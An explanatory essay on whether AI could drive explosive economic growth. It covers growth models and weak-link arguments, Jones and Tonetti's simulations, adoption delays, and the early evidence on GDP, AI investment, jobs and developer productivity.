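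Steady improvement in machines has a much larger effect in an automated economy than in today's. In their 2018 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that growth in an automated economy rises along with A. If A improves by 2% a year in the first row of the table, growth starts at about 5%. After 35 years A has doubled, so the same 25% saving rate adds new capital at twice the rate, and the economy grows at about 13.5%. They call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time.

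### When output also buys ideas

So far we have assumed that ideas arrive at a fixed pace. In practice, people have to look for them. If machines can do research, an economy can use its output to fund more of it. More research produces more ideas, which raise output, which funds still more research.

This loop is powerful because ideas differ from machines in one important way, which the economist Paul Romer built into growth theory in 1990. Two factories can't use the same lathe at once, but they can use the same design. Doubling the factories and their workers, human or machine, is enough to double output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Working against this is the tendency for ideas to become harder to find. A common way to write the balance is

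growth rate of A ∝ R^p / A^q

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and R is research effort. The exponent p measures how well research scales. If p is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent q measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises.

To find out whether growth accelerates, suppose that the human workforce is constant and that fixed shares of output go to machine researchers and to new capital. Research effort and capital then both grow roughly in step with output:

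1. Output is proportional to A × K^a. If capital keeps pace with output, K ∝ A × K^a, which rearranges to K ∝ A^(1/(1−a)).
2. Research effort keeps pace with capital, so R^p ∝ A^(p/(1−a)).
3. Putting this into the research formula gives a growth rate of A proportional to A^(p/(1−a) − q).

If the last exponent is above zero, every advance in A makes the next one come faster. That happens when

p/q + a > 1

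The first term, p/q, is the return to research, and the second, a, is the importance of capital in production. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated p/q at about 0.32 for the United States, meaning that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. With that estimate, growth keeps accelerating if a is above 0.68.

| What machines can do | a | p/q + a | Does growth keep accelerating? |
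|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.65 | No |
| Research and production, but land and other natural resources are fixed | 0.95 | 1.27 | Yes |
| Research and production, with no fixed resources | 1 | 1.32 | Yes |

Trammell and Korinek estimate that automating research alone would raise long-run productivity growth from about a third of the rate of population growth to about half, which would not be explosive. There could still be a burst of progress before growth settles at that rate. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly as many as the number of human researchers now, and that stock has been doubling every ten months. The burst might last long enough to produce machines that can do the rest of the economy's work, and then the lower rows would apply.

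Adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers have grown raises the estimate of p/q to about 0.6, which still isn't enough for research alone to make growth accelerate. But the estimate is an average over very different fields. In semiconductors, p/q may be as high as 5, because chips have improved about five times as fast as the research workforce has grown, though some of that progress may have come from discoveries in other industries. It may also exceed 1 in the software-only loop in AI research.

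Progress in a few such fields could spread to others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors as linked, so that advances in one make the others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This threshold is much lower than in the table because the model treats research as a network. The key unknown is therefore how strongly software research speeds up research on batteries or drugs, which a simulation can't settle.

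Aghion and colleagues also found that partial automation can be enough. If machines do half of the tasks in production and half in research, a and p are both one half, and the condition holds whenever q is below 1. (Trammell found and repaired a wrong step in the published proof.) However, this result depends on a production function in which each task keeps a constant share of spending. If people can't easily make do with less of the tasks that machines can't perform, those tasks hold growth back no matter how good machines become at everything else.

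### How an equation reaches infinity

The simplest equation for growth that feeds on itself is

dY/dt = Y^(1+e), with e above 0

The left side is the increase in output per year. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is Y^e, which rises as output rises. To solve the equation, put everything involving Y on one side, dY / Y^(1+e) = dt, and add up the changes from today's output, Y₀:

Y = (Y₀^(−e) − e × t)^(−1/e)

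The bracket shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero when t = 1/(e × Y₀^e). Output is then infinite because the outer exponent is negative. Y₀^e is today's growth rate, so the time remaining is 1/(e × today's growth rate).

With e = 1 and growth of 3% today, output would reach infinity in 33 years. The first doubling takes 16.7 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Growth passes 30% a year after 30 years, when output is ten times today's. With e = 0.1, the same economy would take 333 years to reach infinity. The date is therefore very sensitive to e, which nobody can measure well.

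Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. Growth would be constant only if e were exactly zero, and it would fade if e were negative. Economists therefore have to explain why rich countries have grown steadily for more than a century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reviewed attempts to do so and found that most need some number in the model to take exactly the right value. The best explanation is that ideas get harder to find but a growing population has supplied ever more researchers. Davidson gives this about a 75% chance of being right. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a lot this century, so the same theory predicts that economic growth will slow without advanced AI and accelerate with it.

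No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation has to stop applying at some point, which might be when growth is 5% a year or when it is 100%. Shortages of land and energy seem unlikely to stop it early. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and the world uses about a thousandth as much energy as it receives in sunlight. Even with no gains in efficiency, output could grow roughly a hundredfold before it reached these limits. At 30% a year, that would take almost 18 years.

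A fixed resource also slows growth before it runs out. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did everything else, the earlier formula g/(1−a) would become g/0.05, so the economy would grow 20 times as fast as ideas, compared with 1.5 times today. Ideas that improved by 1% a year would then produce 20% growth. But if resources were hard to replace, their share would rise as everything else became abundant, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people or machines found better ways to use those resources.

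The speed of building is a tighter limit. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so 30% would be twice the fastest pace that any large country has managed. China grew this fast partly by copying technology from other countries, but it also had to rely on human builders.

The supply of ideas may matter more than any of these. If discoveries depend on experiments that have to follow one another, a million extra researchers could leave the pace almost unchanged. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that better fishermen "would not change what is in the pond". Some machines are also close to physical limits. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 100 billion times faster, while power plants have improved modestly. Power plants can't improve much more because thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can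 get from heat.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections of this kind, including regulation, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the chance of it this century at only about even, assuming that AI can do nearly all work. Small doubts can add up to this much. If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. The real total is lower because the objections aren't independent, since very capable AI would help with several at once. The even odds also rest on models that have never been tested on an economy without human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this, though they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects tasks that are hard to automate to delay it.

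### The argument from long-run history

Growth has already accelerated over thousands of years, a much longer period than most economic forecasts consider. In the data that Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. The researcher David Roodman fitted a curve of the kind in the previous equation to output since 10,000 BCE and found that the curve reaches infinity in 2047. In a version that allows for random shocks, the median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

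The proposed mechanism is the same feedback loop, with people in place of machines. When food was scarce, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek point out that their model of full automation becomes Michael Kremer's 1993 model of early population growth if labour replaces capital. The feedback ended in about 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Machines that could do all human work would restore the feedback, and factories can build machines much faster than families can raise children.

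Kremer found some support in five regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Their order by population in 10,000 BCE matched their order by technology in 1500. The chance of this happening at random is only 1 in 120, so the match is suggestive. But Eurasia, for example, also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain both its farming and its later technology.

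The weakest part of the argument is the data. Nobody measured output in 5000 BCE, and historians reconstruct it largely from rough population estimates. The true history may be completely different from a smooth curve fitted to such figures. Many economists think growth was low and fairly flat until it jumped around the Industrial Revolution. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the jump was slower, spread over several centuries, and doubts that new ideas drove most growth before it. Roodman's own model gives some support to this view, because growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted.

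Recent history fits the curve badly too. If the time for a tenfold rise in the growth rate had kept shrinking as it did between the first two rises, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Davidson reasonably attributes this to falling birth rates, but that means nobody can simply extend the curve to 2047. The date would depend on when machines could take the place of the missing people, which nobody can estimate from ancient data.

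Growth may instead have risen in two separate jumps, with the spread of farming and then with industry. Another jump would still be possible, but two examples in ten thousand years give almost no idea of when to expect it. Erdil and Besiroglu think the basic case for acceleration would hold even if this account of history were wrong. That case depends on machines being able to replace workers cheaply and on returns to research not falling too fast, and economists can study both without knowing what output was in 5000 BCE.

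## What could keep growth slow?

Growth explodes in those models because machines eventually do all the work. If they do only most of it, the tasks left to people may limit output however much the other tasks improve. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way weak links, because production can't do without them. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

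### The arithmetic of weak links

How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose one task's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 0.5, people use about 0.5% more of it relative to everything else, so its share of their spending falls. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 2% more, so its share rises. If the elasticity is zero, people use tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

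Call the elasticity e (it has no connection with the e in the equation for growth that reaches infinity), and divide all tasks into two groups with outputs Y₁ and Y₂. When e is 0.5, total output Y follows

1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂

where a and b are constants. In a competitive economy, the first group's share of income, s, equals its share of the right-hand side. If machines become infinitely productive at those tasks, a/Y₁ falls to zero, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. For any e between 0 and 1, if the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

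(1 − s)^(−e/(1−e))

| Income share of the infinitely productive tasks | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so with e at 0.5, free and unlimited software would give the country a one-time gain of about 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's calculation that output would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. That matches the middle row with e at 0.2.

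Most of the gain also comes from the first increases in productivity. With s at 50% and e at 0.5, making the automated tasks ten times as productive raises output by 82%, and making them infinitely productive raises it by 100%. An AI a thousand times as productive as a person would therefore raise output only a little more than one ten times as productive.

Computers fit this pattern. A desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones shows that computing's share of US output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985, because prices fell about as fast as use grew.

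But the formula may understate the gain, because it assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks do no other work. If they and their equipment moved to the other half of the economy and were just as productive there, that half's output would double. With e at 0.5, total output would quadruple instead of doubling. The elasticity may also rise over time, as firms find ways to use less of whatever is scarce. For example, grocers once paid assistants to fetch every item from behind a counter, until self-service shops had customers do it.

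### Past automation in Jones and Tonetti's model

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses weak links to explain past US growth and simulate the future. The paper came out through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November, but the details here come from the March draft unless a later date is given.

In the model, people and machines can replace each other within a task, but one task can't easily replace another. A farm can till its soil with labourers or a tractor, but extra tilling doesn't make up for a lack of planting. Firms switch a task to machines as soon as machines do it more cheaply. At that moment machines and workers cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker it replaced.

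To measure this, Jones and Tonetti combined official data on US private business since 1950 with data on five industries. No official statistics record when each task was automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over in different years. They call this their "heroic measurement". It implies that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The calculation also assumes that, at any given time, firms automate tasks where labour costs more than average.

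On these figures, machines' productivity at individual tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's in every sector. The gap was at least 3.2 points in agriculture, 3.6 in private business as a whole and 9.5 in computers. With a gap of 3.6 points, a machine that matches a worker today would be about twice as productive as the worker in 20 years.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but existing kinds of machine had still improved as they did. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. People would still have been doing two thirds of the tasks, and those tasks would have been weak links that limited the gains from better machines.

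The size of these effects is much less certain than the mechanism. When Jones and Tonetti halved ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation had happened, the minimum gap fell from 3.6 points to 0.1 for private business and became negative for software. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on an earlier version, attributes only around half of past growth to automation.

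### Their simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, machines take over tasks in research as well as production. Automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. Several assumptions slow this loop: ideas get harder to find, people improve at each task by only 0.5% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. A later version apparently uses 0.2, which makes weak links matter even more.

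The results depend mainly on how fast machines improve. In one simulation, the gap between machines and people keeps growing at its historical rate for private business. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones's slides from May 2026 give these main results:

| Simulation | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 | Growth in 2060 | Income in 2040, compared with the old trend |
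|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | just over 2% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4% higher |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 7.3% | 13% | no meaningful figure if all tasks are automated | 3.2 times as high |

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, a rate the United States has not sustained since. The 13% figure is therefore better read as growth 20 years after machines throughout the economy begin to improve like computers. If that began in 2026, the figure would apply to 2046.

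Beyond 2060 the outcome depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried three possibilities:

| What happens to human tasks | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually take over all of them | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
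| 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth accelerates, then falls to a low rate |

Weak links therefore delay fast growth in this model, but they cap it only if some of them are permanent. Calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class might be permanent weak links. If such tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. At the historical pace, the three futures look the same for about 75 years, so we can't use today's growth figures to predict which one to expect.

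The delay is long because the set of human tasks shrinks slowly. At the historical pace, it shrinks by about 1.7% a year and halves in 41 years. In the fast simulation, it shrinks by 4% a year and halves in 17 years. Automating tasks a little more than twice as fast is therefore enough to turn slow change into an explosion, and that speedup is well within the range AI researchers expect.

### Do the assumptions miss what is new about AI?

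In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) argues that economists could have built the model ten years ago, since it contains nothing specific to AI. He was replying to an early version that showed output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion only after 2100. The fast simulation partly answers this objection, but its pace is still based on the history of computers.

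Coey's most useful objection is that the model assumes new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. The scarcest task is also the most profitable one to improve, so companies should aim their research at it, which could shorten the delay a good deal. However, incentives work only where researchers can find a solution. Schools and hospitals have offered profits for such improvements for decades, yet teaching and nursing remain labour-intensive.

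Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. In a model where people and machines can already replace each other within a task, a digital worker is another kind of machine. It speeds up growth only if it can do tasks that existing machines can't, such as managing a project or negotiating a contract. It would not help with the dementia patient unless it had a capable body.

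Another of Coey's changes would let people and machines do a task together. A nurse with a good AI assistant might care for twice as many patients, which would strengthen a weak link without automating it. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) call for more AI research aimed at this kind of collaboration. Such collaboration would raise growth in the near term, but it wouldn't produce an explosion by itself because the nurse's time would still be limited.

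Coey also doubts that past data can determine how productive research will be. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier results or choose better experiments. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and offers these as changes to test.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. McCluskey thinks robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030 and outperform them at any task on Jones and Tonetti's list that growth requires. Once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity between human tasks and other tasks stops mattering. McCluskey expects inputs such as energy to be the main limits on growth after that.

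McCluskey also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. That is a fair criticism of using the historical pace as a forecast. But McCluskey's own date for automation relies on extending METR's trend to physical work, and the evidence for that is poor. Self-driving software improved much more slowly than coding agents, and most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work. McCluskey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would give very fast growth if it used McCluskey's dates for automation. They therefore disagree mostly about when robots will become capable, and only a little about economics.

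### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be remarkable, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. They have bet that growth will stay below 15%. They also list five conditions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits.

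The first is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. Weak links matter most here, because automating every office job would still leave the manual ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) projects 15% growth by 2030 in its extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Growth stays well below 10% in the other two scenarios. Partial automation may still be enough for a burst of fast growth, but only if it arrives within a few years.

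Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If half of all spending goes on goods that machines then make 100 times cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between those goods and others is 0.5, their share of spending falls from 50% to about 9%. Even if output of those goods kept growing by 30% a year, it would add less than 3 percentage points to economic growth, because growth statistics weight each good by its share of spending. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards things that machines don't fully produce, such as personal services and goods that need scarce materials. One reply is that new products could attract the money, since people in 1900 spent nothing on air travel or antibiotics. But if those products also need human work or scarce inputs, they would limit growth in the same way.

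Firms will invest in producing more only if they expect enough people to buy the extra output. Total income rises with total output, so people as a whole could afford it. But the income could go to people who neither spend it nor invest it in new production, while workers who would have spent it lose their wages. Governments could counter this with lower interest rates, public investment or payments to households. A shortage of demand is therefore a plausible cause of several bad years, but a weaker reason to expect decades of slow growth.

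The fourth condition is that AI doesn't help cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Weak links increase this danger, because damage to one essential task can stop many others. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's calculation for tasks that make up 1% of output. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68%.

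Neely gives two recent accidents as examples. A faulty router at one radio facility in Arkansas grounded flights across the United States, and a failure in Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance delayed more than 1,000 flights. Neither accident came close to cutting output by 68%, partly because people could switch to manual methods. The 68% figure also depends heavily on using an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, the same failure would cut output by about 8%. Jones concludes more broadly that, because of weak links, the harms of AI could arrive sooner than its benefits. Cyber incidents would slow growth for long only if they were frequent or made firms reluctant to use AI.

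The last condition is that automated research makes technology improve explosively. AI research has already sped up, but better AI software doesn't by itself produce better batteries or medicines. This condition may be stricter than necessary, because in a fully automated economy a large one-off rise in output per unit of capital could be enough. That rise would probably still have to come from research.

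Some of the conditions are harder to meet than others. Governments can partly control demand, and societies have long experience of repairing damaged systems. Fast automation and continued spending are harder, because both depend on AI being able to do the work that people most want done and that machines now do worst.

### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Even if AI could do all of that work, firms might take decades to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, and that organisations and laws limit the speed of the last one. They expect adoption to be slowest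 where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Electricity is their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove US factory machinery in 1900 and only about half around 1920. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the same belts and shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and firms could arrange machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) uses David's work to argue that the change was not complete until the 1940s.

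Software can be slow to spread too. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. According to Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese version of Acemoglu's essay, consumers got little benefit from the program over the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible software. Acemoglu expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. Driverless cars have also spread slowly, and make up a small share of traffic more than 20 years after a US defence agency held a desert race for them in 2005.

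Even if AI is adopted successfully, it might not raise growth. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all changed daily life, but US income per person still grew by about 2% a year. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of an article on AI and growth, Jones (2026) suggests that these technologies may have kept growth from falling, in which case AI might do the same. Jones treats this "business as usual" future and a large acceleration as the two ends of a range of possible outcomes over the next 25 to 30 years. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which contacted Jones after the article was finished.

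The main reply is that AI could help with its own adoption, which none of these technologies could do. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent could connect itself to a firm's old software, write the manuals and train the staff. It could also use the same programs and accounts as an employee, so a firm could try it without rebuilding much. New companies could organise themselves around agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

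This reply is strongest for office work in lightly regulated industries. In the hospital billing example, an agent might connect itself to the patient records in an afternoon, but it couldn't decide who is liable for its errors, make a regulator approve a medicine sooner, or make patients trust a machine. New firms can't easily avoid these obstacles, because hospitals, banks and airlines need licences.

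Even partly shortening the delay in adoption would raise growth substantially. Suppose AI will eventually double output. If firms take 50 years to adopt it, as they did with electricity and computers, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. If adoption took 20 years, it would add about 3.5 points, and if it took ten, about 7. If agents shortened adoption to five years, it would add about 15 points, enough to count as explosive growth until adoption was complete.

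## What has AI done to output and jobs so far?

Official figures don't yet show a jump of that size. US gross domestic product (GDP), the official measure of output, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but quarterly growth varies a lot. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Growth averaged a little over 2% over the four quarters to September 2026, below the 3.1% average since 1947 reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

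Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should show the effects of using AI more directly. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter and by 2.4% over the year, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the revised December release. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the recent period begins three years before ChatGPT came out, and 2.3% is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

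### Building AI and using it

Building data centres adds to GDP while the work lasts, even if no one uses the computers afterwards. Using AI also adds to GDP if people get more done with it. Only gains from use could sustain explosive growth, but most estimates of AI's contribution to GDP measure data-centre construction.

These estimates range from almost nothing to almost all of US growth, largely because of imports, which GDP leaves out. According to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*, imported parts make up roughly 75% of the cost of a data centre, so a $100 million centre would add about $25 million to US GDP. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reports the note's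 result for early 2026 as 0.63 of the 1.6 percentage points of GDP growth. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, compares several definitions.

| Estimate | Period | Adjusted for imports? | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard University | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
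| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 39% |
| Knightley, all information equipment, software and data centres | Year to mid-2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to mid-2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to mid-2026 | Yes | 36% |

Knightley estimates that the technology boom accounted for about a third of economic growth. This may overstate AI's contribution, because the official accounts don't count AI separately and the totals include ordinary office computers and software. Other business investment also fell for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks the boom displaced some of it. If so, the economy would have lost less than a third of its growth without the boom.

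Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If a country spends 2% of its GDP on data centres every year, that spending keeps GDP higher but no longer makes it grow. Investment is still rising quickly. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%.

Rising share prices have contributed too, since people spend more when their investments gain value. Knightley estimates that this effect has raised US consumer spending by about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. But Knightley attributes the whole rise in household financial assets since ChatGPT's release to AI, which surely didn't cause all of it.

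### Who uses AI, and who pays?

Many people took up AI quickly. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) found that 55% of people and 37% of workers in the United States were using generative AI in August 2025. Firms are also using AI more, especially large ones, but Soto and colleagues cite surveys in which use remains shallow even where most firms report using AI.

Workers use AI much more when their employers promote it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect early, including accounting, law and software development. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

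Payment is a stricter test of AI's value than use, because people presumably pay only for what they think is worth the price. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month. That comes to only about $1 billion a year nationwide.

Businesses pay much more. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing. That is $68 billion at an annual rate, or about 0.2% of US GDP, though some customers are abroad. Curiosity alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise in a year. But revenue is a poor measure of what AI adds to output. Some buyers are experimenting, others resell the service inside their own products, and a firm that gets $10 of value from $1 of AI adds only $1 to Anthropic's revenue.

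### Jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same ADP client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much language models could affect their tasks, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

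Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (1 − 89/110), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not lose young workers from those jobs any faster. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

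Some details suggest AI is contributing to the declines. They are largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and don't appear where people mostly use it as an assistant. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work.

Other details make the cause less clear. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it halves after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at much of what universities teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already weakening before ChatGPT was released.

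The size of the effect is uncertain too. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Humlum and Vestergaard can better isolate AI's effect because they know who used it. They linked their survey to Danish records of pay and hours, then compared changes for people who adopted chatbots with changes for similar people who didn't. By December 2024, the two groups' earnings and hours had changed almost identically, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but firms that promoted chatbots accounted for no more of the decline than other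 firms.

This is good evidence that chatbots did not replace many Danish workers in those two years. But comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any effect that both groups share. For example, it would not reveal a fall in trainee hiring if firms that had not yet bought AI also stopped hiring trainees because they expected to need fewer. The data also end before the best agents could complete a one-hour software task, so they are weak evidence about agents that can complete much longer ones.

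Call centres are a useful case because chatbots do much of the same work. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Moving jobs to poorer countries can't explain a fall in the worldwide total. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but it would also fit customers switching to apps and websites. But in the Philippines, the industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to a November 2026 article in The Straits Times. That figure includes other outsourced office work, and the country could also be winning a larger share of a shrinking business.

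Companies' own explanations for job cuts are less reliable. Knightley cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which employers blamed AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total. The firm warns that mentioning AI can please investors. A company that hired too many people therefore has an obvious reason to blame AI for its cuts.

### Time saved at work

Software developers should be among the first workers to benefit from AI, but measuring how much time they save has proved difficult. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

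METR's February 2026 results are more favourable but less reliable. They show a speed-up of about 1.2 times for developers who had taken part before and 1.04 times for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR explained in its progress report that month that participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many participants also ran several agents at once, so they may have finished three two-hour tasks in the same two hours, and the time per task no longer shows how much a developer gets done.

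Developers report much larger gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

Epoch AI looked at finished work instead, using 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those hours, and a project that builds an AI coding tool is close to a best case for gains from AI.

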